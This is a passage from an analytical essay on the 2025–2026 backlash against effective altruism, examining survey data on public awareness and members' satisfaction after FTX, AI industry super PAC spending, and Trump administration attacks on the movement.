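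*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 19 November 2026) argues that effective altruists have become too friendly with the AI industry and too willing to let machines inherit the future, and that humanists should lead the opposition instead. In the same publication, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes the related argument that utilitarians at AI companies, who want the greatest total happiness, picture a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it.

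The movement's ties to AI companies are easy to document. Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, two of the movement's largest donors, were among Anthropic's first investors. Holden Karnofsky later moved there from Open Philanthropy. Safety research has also helped the companies sell AI. Davis cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make AI do what people want, and it helped turn clumsy text generators into ChatGPT.

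Singer credits effective altruists with inspiring the heads of AI companies to call for pacing, and on this view their closeness to the industry made them useful. Coxon and Hubinger were indeed listened to because they knew the companies from inside, and Anthropic did let outside evaluators in. A movement that had boycotted the industry would have been less compromised but probably less influential. But Coxon spoke freely only on leaving, and Anthropic promised to slow down after years of helping to speed up the race.

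The financial conflict of interest is growing. Suppose a foundation aligned with the movement holds $10 billion in Anthropic shares and Congress considers a ban on training more powerful models. If the ban would halve the share price, it would cost the foundation $5 billion, about ten times what Coefficient Giving spent on long-term risk in 2025. The trustees might support the ban anyway, and they could remove most of the conflict by selling the shares early. Until they sell, anyone who hears them argue against a ban has reason to wonder whether the shares influenced their position.

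Hendrycks's worry about blissful AIs is harder to assess. If digital minds could be happy, and if only the total amount of happiness matters, then replacing humanity with a larger number of happy machines would be an improvement. The conclusion follows from the premises, but many effective altruists reject the idea that only total happiness matters, and someone can want to treat conscious machines decently without wanting them to take over. Singer, a prominent utilitarian, describes the cause as making AI "go well for humanity".

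These critics don't fit the idea of a backlash run by the AI industry. Alexander's comparison predates the industry's super PACs by three years, and those groups would have no reason to fund a movement more willing to stop AI.

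## Surveys of the public and of the movement's own members

Most Americans have never heard of effective altruism. In the most careful surveys, only 1–2% of adults can say even roughly what it is, and that share doesn't seem to have risen after FTX collapsed. A national poll can therefore show how people react to a description of the movement, but it will include very few of its existing critics, most of whom know it well enough to dislike something in particular about it. A survey of about 5,600 adults in early 2025 included perhaps ten to thirty people who already knew about the movement and disliked it.

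Most of these figures come from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has a stake in the results because it advises donors and charities, many of them in the movement. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, a post on the movement's forum, notes that Rethink Priorities has also launched its own fund, which divides donations between global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. But its results on public awareness are much less flattering to the movement than those of the polling company YouGov, because it checks whether people who claim to know about the movement actually do.

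### Claiming to know a term

Many people will tell a pollster they have heard of effective altruism when they aren't sure. The term can sound familiar because they know what both words mean, the words sound natural together, and they may have seen them in a headline a few years ago. *How many people have heard of effective altruism*, Rethink Priorities' account of an early survey, attributes these answers mostly to people not wanting to look ignorant. On this view, few respondents lie outright, and most give themselves the benefit of the doubt.

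Surveys can detect false claims of familiarity by asking about something that doesn't exist. In its Pulse surveys, which track American attitudes to charity and to the causes effective altruists favour, Rethink Priorities showed people a list of terms that included an invented one, "Globally Neutral Advocacy". About 8% of adults claimed to have heard of it, compared with 12% for effective altruism and 5% for longtermism. When the researchers asked about people, William MacAskill and Nick Bostrom, who are famous inside the movement, were recognised about as often as Jim Spacer, whom the researchers had made up.

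Subtracting the 8% from the 12% does not show that 4% of adults really know about effective altruism. An invented term can show that people over-claim, but not how much they over-claim for a different term, because some phrases attract more false claims than others. "Effective giving" got 21%, probably because everyone can imagine giving that is effective. The Humane League, an animal charity with ties to the movement, also did surprisingly well in the first Pulse survey, and the researchers agreed with readers who suspected that people had confused it with the much better-known Humane Society.

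Rethink Priorities therefore bases its estimate on follow-up questions. Respondents who pick effective altruism from the list must say whether they have at least a basic understanding of it. Those who say yes must then explain it in their own words, and the researchers grade the explanations, failing any definition copied from a website. An explanation passes the strict test only if it refers unambiguously to a core idea of the movement, such as doing as much good as possible through donations or a career, or to someone associated with the movement. A looser test accepts vaguer allusions to the same ideas.

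To take some invented answers, "giving to whichever charity saves the most lives per dollar" should pass the strict test. "Using evidence to be more charitable" might pass only the looser one, and "helping people in an effective way" should fail, since anybody could guess it from the name. "That thing Sam Bankman-Fried was into" passes the strict test, because knowing about a scandal counts as knowing about the movement. Counting such answers makes sense for measuring awareness, but it affects the figures on attitudes, because some people know the movement only through the scandal.

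The tests probably also miss some people who have heard of effective altruism, such as someone who read an article about it in 2022 and has since forgotten what it said. The graded figures are best read as the share of adults who can say something about the movement. That share is more useful here, because someone who has forgotten what effective altruism is is unlikely to be part of a backlash against it.

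*How many people have heard of effective altruism* points out that comparisons between names are safer than the percentages themselves, because people over-claim familiarity with everything. In early 2025, 63% of adults said they knew Doctors Without Borders and 59% the Gates Foundation. The figures were only 6% for GiveWell, 4% for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), under 3% for Giving What We Can and about 1% for 80,000 Hours. GiveWell is plainly obscure next to the Gates Foundation, whether half of the people who said they knew it were mistaken or none were.

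### One in five, or one in a hundred

In 2023 YouGov polled 1,000 Americans and reported that 22% were familiar with effective altruism and that 81% of those approved or strongly approved of it. If this were right, more than fifty million American adults would have known about the movement within a year of its best-known donor's bankruptcy, and most of them would have approved of it.

In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey of 6,130 people, 19% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but only 2.6% remained after the strictest checks, and the researchers suspected that even this was too high. They polled again on 6 October 2023, days after Bankman-Fried's trial began, because the FTX scandal might have made the movement better known. About 16% of adults claimed to have heard of effective altruism (margin of error 13.0% to 20.4%). After the researchers checked the answers, the estimate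 fell to 3% (1.7% to 4.4%), and on stricter grading it fell to about 1%.

About as many people claimed familiarity when YouGov asked as when Rethink Priorities did, but YouGov, unlike Rethink Priorities, did not follow up on those claims. Asking people whether they are familiar with something also encourages them to say yes, because agreeing is easier than admitting ignorance to a stranger.

The approval rating is even less reliable than the awareness figure. Of YouGov's 1,000 respondents, 220 claimed to be familiar with effective altruism. If only 3% of the sample, or 30 people, really were, the other 190 were reacting to a pleasant-sounding phrase. An 81% approval rating amounts to about 178 people, all of whom could have been among those 190, even if all 30 people who knew the movement detested it. I doubt they did, but the poll can't rule it out.

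The main national surveys of awareness give the following picture.

| When | Pollster | Adults surveyed | Claimed to have heard of it | Passed the looser test | Passed the strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before FTX collapsed | Rethink Priorities | 6,130 | 19% | – | 2.6% |
| 2023 | YouGov | 1,000 | 22% | no test | no test |
| October 2023 | Rethink Priorities | – | 16% | 3% | about 1% |
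| July–September 2024 | Rethink Priorities (Pulse wave 1) | 4,890 | 12% | 2% | under 1% |
| February–April 2025 | Rethink Priorities (Pulse wave 2) | about 5,600 | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |

The strict figure seems to fall from 2.6% to under 1%, but the checks changed between surveys, so this may not be a real decline. The two Pulse waves used the same method and showed no reliable change. The table shows little if any sign that the scandal made effective altruism well known.

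### FTX and the public

FTX was much better known than the movement it had funded. In Pulse wave 2, 16% of adults claimed to know FTX, down three points from the previous year, and 20% claimed to know Bankman-Fried, down two points. Even allowing for over-claiming, many Americans who knew that a cryptocurrency tycoon had gone to prison did not know that he called himself an effective altruist.

This fits what people said when pollsters asked about the movement directly. By one published count from the surveys after the collapse, 233 respondents had heard of effective altruism, and 18 of them mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what the term meant or where they had first come across it. Those 18 were 1.1% of everyone surveyed and 7.7% of those who had heard of the movement. The count leaves out anyone who gave a textbook definition but thought less of effective altruists because of the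 fraud, since pollsters did not ask about that.

A smaller count, of nine respondents, comes from a different survey, the first wave of Pulse in 2024, so it doesn't contradict the 18. *Pulse 2024* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reports that all nine felt negatively about effective altruism. They made up more than half of the respondents who knew the movement and disliked it, so there were at most 17 such people in the sample of 4,890.

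In the same survey, 51% of people who passed the strict test were positive about the movement and 38% were negative, compared with 70% and 22% of those who passed at least the looser test. This is weak evidence that people like effective altruism less the better they know it, because anyone who mentioned FTX automatically passed the strict test. All nine people who did so were hostile, enough to shift the result considerably in such a small group.

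The second wave has somewhat better evidence that FTX hurt the movement's reputation. *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Elsey and Moss, 2025) compared people who knew of both effective altruism and FTX with people who knew only of effective altruism. On the strict test, those who knew of FTX gave the movement an average rating of 4.4, against 5.6 for the others; on the looser test, the averages were 4.5 and 5.5. Gaps this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. They don't quite prove that the scandal changed anyone's mind, because people who follow financial news may differ from others in other ways, and some may have disliked the movement already. Still, it would be strange if a large fraud by the movement's most famous donor had not hurt its reputation among people who had heard of both.

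### What people who know the movement think of it

In the second wave, between 65% and 70% of people who knew effective altruism were at least slightly positive about it, depending on the test, and between 20% and 28% were negative. A few months earlier, the figures on the strict test were 51% and 38%. The difference probably isn't a real recovery, because fewer than 1% of respondents passed the strict test in each wave, leaving at most about fifty people in each group. Two groups of that size can easily differ by up to 18 percentage points by chance in sampling, and the negative share fell by about ten. Elsey and Moss themselves found no reliable change in attitudes among people who knew the movement.

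The same problem rules out most of the comparisons that would help explain the backlash. To learn whether conservatives who know about effective altruism turned against it faster than liberals did, a pollster would have to divide those fifty people by party and compare groups of twenty or so. Reliably detecting a ten-point change in a group's opinion requires several hundred people from that group in each survey. If 1% of adults know about effective altruism, the pollster would have to interview tens of thousands of people twice. It would be cheaper to survey groups in which more people know the movement, such as congressional staff or software engineers.

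People who know about effective altruism are an unusual group, so national surveys can miss changes in their opinion. They are mostly between 25 and 45, with high incomes and a lot of education. Men are two to three times as likely as women to know about it. Graduates of a set of top universities are more aware of it than other graduates, and other work by Rethink Priorities suggests that awareness on elite American campuses could average over 10%. Awareness in Silicon Valley may well be higher still. If investors in San Francisco had all turned against effective altruism in November 2023, after the fight over Sam Altman's job at OpenAI, a national survey of a few thousand people would hardly have detected it.

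The flood of hostile posts in September 2026 could have been sincere even though few people knew what effective altruism was. The United States has roughly 265 million adults. If 1–2% of them know the movement, and 20–28% of those dislike it, then between half a million and a million and a half Americans already had an unfavourable opinion of it in early 2025. This rough estimate rests on a few dozen answers, but even a tenth of the lower figure would be 50,000 people. Thousands of them could post about it in the same week without anybody paying them. A campaign could also have found many sincere critics to amplify.

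### What strangers make of the idea

Rethink Priorities wrote a short description for everyone else and asked for their reaction. It described effective altruists as people who use reasoning and evidence to find the best ways of doing good and then act on what they find, and gave the example of comparing charities by how much they achieve per dollar. It added that the movement mostly supports charities working on global poverty, factory farming or long-term risks such as AI.

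In early 2025, 57% of people who hadn't heard of effective altruism responded positively to a paragraph describing it, 36% were neutral and 7% were negative. People who already knew of the movement were less often neutral, and three or four times as likely to be negative. This doesn't prove that knowing about effective altruism makes people dislike it, because those who know of it are also younger, richer and more often male, and those who hadn't heard of it were judging only the description.

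The paragraph is also favourable to effective altruism. It emphasises reasoning and evidence, which hardly anyone opposes, and mentions AI only at the very end, as an example of something a charity might work on. A less friendly writer could have said, just as accurately, that some effective altruists pay for research on the welfare of shrimp, think a stranger abroad matters as much as a neighbour, and want the government to slow down AI. Respondents would surely have viewed the movement less favourably. The description suits Rethink Priorities' aim of learning how the public sees charity that focuses on cost-effectiveness, but it is less useful for predicting how people will respond once opponents start describing the movement. More than a third of the public had no opinion either way, so others could still shape many people's views.

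Public support had begun to cool somewhat before the organised campaigns started. Between the first and second survey waves, positive reactions to the same description fell slightly, and more people were neutral. Rethink Priorities found the decline in almost every demographic group, with the largest drops among Republicans, older people and those with less education. The share of Republicans who reacted positively fell from 59% in summer 2024 to 50% in spring 2025, while the share of Democrats fell from 73% to 67%. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to react negatively, at 10% against 4%.

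The super PAC Leading the Future can't have caused the decline, because it was launched four months after the second wave ended in April 2025. Attacks on effective altruism by name can't have had much to do with it either, since these respondents had never heard of the movement. They were reacting to the idea itself, or to the causes in the description. The period between the two surveys included a presidential election, JD Vance's remarks about putting fellow citizens first, and the Trump administration's first cuts to foreign aid. Some Republicans may have become cooler towards a movement that sends money to poor people abroad. This is a guess, and the overall shift was small, but it fits the view that national conservatives later found an audience already moving in their direction.

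The surveys also suggest that effective altruism's appeal is not limited to young men in technology. Women, Black adults and Hispanic adults liked the description more than the public as a whole did, though they were less likely than average to know of the movement. Rethink Priorities sees them as people the movement has failed to reach. It also acknowledges that they might like any other charitable idea just as much, so the finding doesn't show that they would join.

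None of these surveys was collecting responses in September 2026. Singer cited a newer result in October, writing that effective altruism "enjoys majority support" among people familiar with its tenets, and contrasted this with President Trump's low approval rating. His source is The Economist's article of 1 October 2026, "How effective altruism conquered the world". Singer doesn't give the wording of the question, the number of people counted as familiar, or how the pollster decided who was familiar. The last detail matters most because the claim is only about those people.

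In a poll of 1,500 people that took respondents at their word, about 180 would claim to know effective altruism, based on the 12% in Pulse, but only 15 to 30 would be able to explain it. The majority would consist mostly of people who like the sound of the name, as in YouGov's poll. If the pollster read out a description first, the result would resemble the 57% that Rethink Priorities got from people unfamiliar with the movement. If the pollster tested respondents' knowledge properly, too few would qualify for a majority to mean much. Singer's claim is quite likely to be true, since every earlier survey that asked found more approval than disapproval. But support could still have fallen seriously among the people who know the movement best, and it is a stretch to compare the movement with a president whom nearly every American has an opinion about.

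### The movement's own members

The collapse of FTX did much more damage inside the movement than outside it. In December 2022 Rethink Priorities, with the Centre for Effective Altruism, asked members how the collapse had affected their view of the community, its organisations and its leaders. The 1,312 respondents rated their satisfaction with the community 0.54 points lower on average than they remembered it being at the start of November, and the median rating fell from 8 to 7.

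The average fell by only half a point, but 43% of the 951 people who gave both ratings were less satisfied than before. Another 53% felt the same and 4% were more satisfied. Two-thirds of those who became less satisfied lowered their rating by a single point. Rethink Priorities also estimated that 69% would choose "before" if they had to say when they had been more satisfied, counting everyone whose rating fell and half of those whose rating stayed the same. The figure would have been 50% if FTX had made no difference.

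Relying on memory is a weakness here, because people who feel let down may recall having been happier than they were. But the movement's annual survey had opened before the collapse, so the researchers could also compare earlier respondents with later ones, without relying on memory. Satisfaction fell over time in that comparison too. The most committed members tend to fill in the survey first, which could have produced the same pattern, but satisfaction fell among both more and less committed members.

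Trust suffered more visibly. Of the respondents, 31% said they had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leadership, excluding those who had worked for Bankman-Fried's companies. Because of the collapse, 58% had concerns about the organisations that run and fund the movement, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism and Open Philanthropy; 55% had concerns about the community and its norms; and 48% had concerns about the leaders of those organisations. Large majorities still tended to trust the main organisations. Respondents trusted Open Philanthropy most, followed by 80,000 Hours, with the Centre for Effective Altruism last.

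Respondents judged the philosophy much less harshly than the people in charge of it. A quarter said the collapse had given them concerns about effective altruism's principles, and two-thirds said it had not. Members mostly thought that something had gone wrong with their institutions, whereas outside critics tend to argue that Bankman-Fried was acting on the philosophy. Members are not impartial judges of their own beliefs, however, and anyone who had rejected the principles had little reason to stay and fill in a survey.

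Members disagreed about what to do next. While 47% thought the community had responded well so far and 21% thought it hadn't, 39% wanted it to look very different as a result and 42% did not. Those who favoured work on poverty and mental health had more concerns on every question than those who favoured work on long-term risks such as AI, and were more likely to want big changes. The complaint that the movement presents itself as charitable while focusing on AI reflects the same division, which existed among members years before officials in Washington took up the subject. Satisfaction with the community, however, fell by a similar amount in all the groups the researchers compared.

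More than a third of respondents (38%) said they were now less likely to associate themselves publicly with effective altruism. In arguments about who is "EA-linked", opponents often take it as evidence of concealment when someone with old ties to the movement declines the label. The survey suggests that some of these people decline it because they find the name embarrassing. Outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart, and a person can have both.

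Satisfaction within the movement did not soon recover from the collapse of FTX. Rethink Priorities measured average satisfaction at 6.99 out of 10 after the collapse and 6.77 about a year later. A different mix of respondents could explain such a small fall, but satisfaction would probably have risen by then if the collapse had been only a passing shock.

### Who answers, and who has left

All these figures on members come from people who chose to respond. Singer estimates that the movement has tens of thousands of members. If it has 30,000, about one in 23 answered the FTX questions. Most respondents were moderately or highly involved, as in every annual survey.

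The researchers checked for bias. Of the people they invited to answer the extra questions about FTX, 80.1% agreed. Before the collapse, 83.1% had agreed to answer a different set of optional questions, so the subject of FTX doesn't seem to have attracted or repelled many people who were already taking the survey. Men were more likely than others to answer the FTX questions (82% against 76%) and had fewer concerns about the community, which may have made the results look slightly better than they should. However, 300 of the 1,312 respondents had already completed the annual survey and came back through a separate link to give their views on FTX, so they probably had stronger views than most.

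A bigger problem is that surveys of members miss the people who have left. If ninety of a hundred members rate their satisfaction at 8 and ten rate it at 3, the average is 7.5. If those ten quit, the average rises to 8, although nobody is any happier. A survey of members will therefore tend to understate a backlash that drives people out, especially over longer periods. This makes the year-on-year drop from 6.99 to 6.77 more worrying, since the most disappointed people had had a year in which to leave.

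How people spend their money and time should be better evidence than what they tell a pollster, though it can also mislead. Giving What We Can's growth since its launch shows that the movement hasn't collapsed, but a membership total changes slowly when opinion shifts, because it adds up sign-ups from many years and may include members who have quietly lost faith and stopped donating. New pledges per year would be more revealing, particularly if they fell after November 2022 or September 2026.

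Large donors' spending is an even weaker measure of popularity. According to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, Coefficient Giving is the biggest funder of organisations that encourage people to give effectively or to choose high-impact careers. Its budget for this work had been about $10 million a year, of which about $7 million went to groups that promote effective giving. In 2026 the budget rose to about $30 million. Because most of the money comes from one couple who still support the movement, it can triple its spending on recruiting in the same year that the US government attacks it, whatever the public thinks.

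## What officials, companies and political groups said, did and spent

The Trump administration was already quarrelling in public with AI safety advocates by October 2025, eleven months before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The argument was then mostly about who should write AI law. Congress had considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which Anthropic opposed. California had then adopted SB 53, which requires the leading AI companies to disclose more about their work, and Anthropic was the only major developer to back it.

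### Accusations and subpoenas in 2025

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when a company gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, usually at the expense of smaller competitors. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

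Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, shared one of Sacks's posts and extended the attack to effective altruism. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports his argument that effective altruists and the AI safety lobby had traditionally allied with the left and were angry about losing influence. He wrote that an "AI safety industrial complex" was using California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". Krishnan was roughly right about effective altruists' politics, since 70% of them lean left in a 2024 survey that Forlini cites. His complaint about California is weaker, because campaigners who fail in Washington commonly try the states, just as companies that dislike state laws commonly ask Washington to override them.

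Nearly everyone who joined the argument had a stake in it. The investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". Sacks, who had founded a venture capital firm, accused Hoffman of funding "dirty tricks" against the president. Elon Musk, who ran a competing AI company, endorsed Sacks in one word. On 21 October Dario Amodei published a statement in which he complained of "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's policies and said he strongly agreed with Vice-President JD Vance.

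Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic. He pointed out that the White House had just approved its Claude app for government use, and said the company had chosen to present itself "as a foe of the Trump administration". His claim had some basis, since Amodei had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord" and had criticised the administration over exports of AI chips to China.

That same week OpenAI was defending its use of subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) against non-profits that had criticised it. It had served two in early August, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). One was addressed to Encode, a small AI safety group that had helped draft SB 53, and the other to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin revealed them the weekend before Sacks's post.

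The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports Calvin's account that a sheriff came to his home with a demand for his communications about SB 53 with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also wanted to know who funded Encode and what contact it had with Musk, who was suing OpenAI. Calvin believed that the company was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics and to imply that Musk was behind them all. He said that Musk had never funded or spoken to Encode and had nothing to do with SB 53.

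Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had sided with Musk early on and so had become part of the wider case. He said OpenAI wanted to find out whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He added that serving papers through a sheriff was standard procedure and that the company was not suing Encode or Calvin. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only sent comments on aligning the bill with other standards. Calvin said OpenAI had asked the governor to gut it.

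Tyler Johnston's group, The Midas Project, had received a nearly identical subpoena, which demanded all its communications with journalists, lawmakers, other advocacy groups and former OpenAI staff. Johnston wrote that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". He noted that officials in California and Delaware were about to decide whether OpenAI could become a for-profit company worth up to $500 billion, a change his group had questioned in an open letter.

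Kwon's explanation covers the questions about Musk's money fairly well but the other requests badly. Encode's emails with legislators about a transparency law would have little bearing on Musk's lawsuit unless Musk was behind the law, and a request for every message to every journalist goes well beyond a search for hidden funders. American lawyers often demand far more than they expect to get, so the breadth of the requests isn't proof of a plan to intimidate, but a tiny non-profit still has to pay a lawyer to deal with them. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. He thought Musk really was out to get the company, but he still wanted it to avoid becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

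The subpoenas and Sacks's accusations were probably not a joint offensive, although both became news within four days. OpenAI had served the subpoenas two months earlier, and Calvin, the recipient, chose when to publicise them.

### The industry's political groups

Three groups did most of the organised political work against state regulation of AI, or promised to.

| Group | Launched | Legal form | Sum announced | Must it name its donors? |
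|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | August 2025 | Super PAC network | about $100 million | Yes |
| Build American AI | October 2025 | Non-profit | at least $10 million for advertising | No |
| Innovation Council Action | March 2026 | Non-profit | more than $100 million | No |

Accelerationists were organising before the large sums arrived. In 2024 the writer Brian Chau and some allies set up a non-profit in Washington, Alliance for the Future, to oppose AI regulation. It too can keep its donors private.

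Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. According to Fortune (2025), its backers at the launch included Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz, and it promised to support friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, have given $25 million each. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors. Its method came from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that built a huge fund for the 2024 elections, rewarded its friends and punished its opponents.

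Leading the Future has one arm for each party, and their advertisements differ accordingly. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, studied more than 300 online video campaigns paid for by AI groups. In Utah, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, praised a candidate who had "fought back against MAGA". Another advertisement, in Texas, recommended a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Neither slogan is about AI, and such advertisements are very unlikely to make viewers dislike effective altruists.

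Super PACs must name their donors, but the public may not learn where the money ends up. Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog alleges that this broke the disclosure rules. Leading the Future didn't respond to The Intercept's questions.

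Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, is a dark-money group, meaning a political non-profit that need not disclose its donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the group would spend eight figures on advertising by the following spring, promoting federal rules and criticising politicians who wanted state ones. Leading the Future's two heads, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, promised to "expose and challenge the misinformation being spread by ideological groups". They named no group, but AI safety organisations were the obvious candidates. The industry-funded network publicly announced this paid campaign against ideological opponents eleven months before the September 2026 wave, although the non-profit's donors remain undisclosed.

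Innovation Council Action, a group devoted to Trump's agenda, grew out of dissatisfaction with Leading the Future. The White House was reportedly unhappy that AI investors were funding a network that also helped Democrats, and Vlasto had once been press secretary to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. Macias (2026) reported in *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* that Sacks championed the new group at its launch on 29 March 2026, when it planned to spend more than $100 million backing candidates who favoured deregulation. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) added that the group meant to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to choose whom to help or oppose.

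In June, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no spending by the group on federal elections, no donations to other committees and no advertisements on Google or Meta. One of the group's officers had filed to dissolve it on 29 April and withdrawn the request 11 minutes later. The next day he closed a political committee that had listed the same website as the group. A video about American AI companies, posted in late April, had 15 views. The group replied that earlier reports of its spending and structure were accurate and had never concerned the committee he closed.

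A dark-money group doesn't have to report its total spending until it files its annual tax return, so Innovation Council Action may have paid for things other than elections. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* links the group and Build American AI to influencers who were probably paid. But the $100 million figure for the scale of the campaign against AI safety comes from a press announcement.

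Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors had donated $180 million to political groups before the midterms. That total covers donors on both sides, including Anthropic, which has backed Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards.

### What the money did in the midterms

The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, ran for Congress. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had punished an opponent, as Fairshake's method required, but had not gained a friendlier member of Congress. Bores said afterwards that the spending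 had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

After that the network became cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from election filings that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. The two networks together had spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

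A group that mostly backs safe candidates can claim a high success rate whether or not its spending affects the results. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

Some summaries overstate the cost of the AI industry's defeat. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the two industries' groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, and spent $74.7 million on those nine. Cryptocurrency groups spent about $170 million of the $250 million in the title, including $58.6 million on three races they lost. AI groups, including Public First, spent about $79 million across 68 seats.

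Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If the aim was to win competitive seats, the election results support his claim. But a fund can also frighten legislators it never advertises against, and election results don't measure that effect.

### The administration before September

Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes the administration's move towards AI safety in the spring of 2026. Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. In February 2025 Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". About a year later Anthropic developed Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that officials considered it a national security risk. The White House then discussed an executive order on government review of powerful models before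 their release, an idea it had scrapped when Trump took office. Google, Microsoft and Musk's company agreed to give the government early access to their models.

Administration officials continued to fight state AI laws. They pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills that would have made AI companies more open about safety. The administration's concern about hacking was compatible with its opposition to state regulation, though the combination was awkward to explain.

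The government's relationship with Anthropic was much worse. The company refused to change its Pentagon contract to permit "all lawful use" of its models, and the government declared it a supply-chain risk. While one group of officials worked to remove Anthropic's models from government, another tried to get agencies access to Mythos. PBS News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled for the company in late August.

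Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused supporters of effective altruism of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". This is his best-known remark about the movement, and it probably comes from this contract dispute. Forlini quotes it alongside officials' statements from September, but a complaint about pressure on the military fits the contract dispute much better than a debate about human extinction.

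### September 2026

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September, and by Thursday the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, had dismissed his warning about AI. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Michael also confirmed that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had moved away from Anthropic. Claims Journal carried the story the next day in *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). The Pentagon had just lost to Anthropic in court, so Michael was not a neutral judge of the warning.

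On Saturday 12 September the heads of four competing developers spoke in favour of slowing down, so the administration could no longer treat Coxon's warning as the opinion of one company's staff. One of the four, Musk, had sided with Sacks against Anthropic the year before.

Trump answered on Monday 14 September. "The robots will not be taking over," he told Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies train their models on. "The whole thing is a hoax." Trump also wrote on social media, Scribner reports, that fears of AI were a hoax on a par with "Russiagate" and his own impeachments, which he blames on his political enemies. A forecast can be badly wrong without being a hoax, and several of the people forecasting danger from AI stood to lose money if governments acted on their warnings.

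Early that week the Defense Department also posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, adding that the United States would continue to be "AI DOMINANT". The post came from an account called DoWCTO, named for Michael's job as the department's chief technology officer. The same account shared a clip of Michael telling Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". The department's statements and Michael's therefore came largely from the same office.

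By Tuesday Scribner had also quoted Sacks, who had left his White House post to chair the president's council of science advisers. Sacks said organisations linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation and would handicap the country against its competitors. His reaction to Coxon repeated an older idea. Platformer had quoted the phrase in the spring, and Krishnan had used a very similar one in October 2025.

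On Thursday 17 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy, and illustrated the story with the Pentagon's post. "Campaign" seems a fair word, because several officials attacked the same little-known movement in the same few days, some of them through government accounts. They may have coordinated the attacks, but the campaign wasn't inauthentic, since the Pentagon posted its slogan under its own name.

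Officials may have chosen effective altruism as a target partly because most people had no opinion of it yet. "Effective altruist" also sounds more foreign and more ideological than "worried computer scientist". Forlini suggests that opponents of regulation used culture-war language to discredit a broader public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. She reports that the administration feared a slowdown in AI development would help China and might crash a stock market that AI shares had lifted. These would be ordinary political motives, and officials could have them while honestly believing that fears about AI were nonsense.

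### The memo

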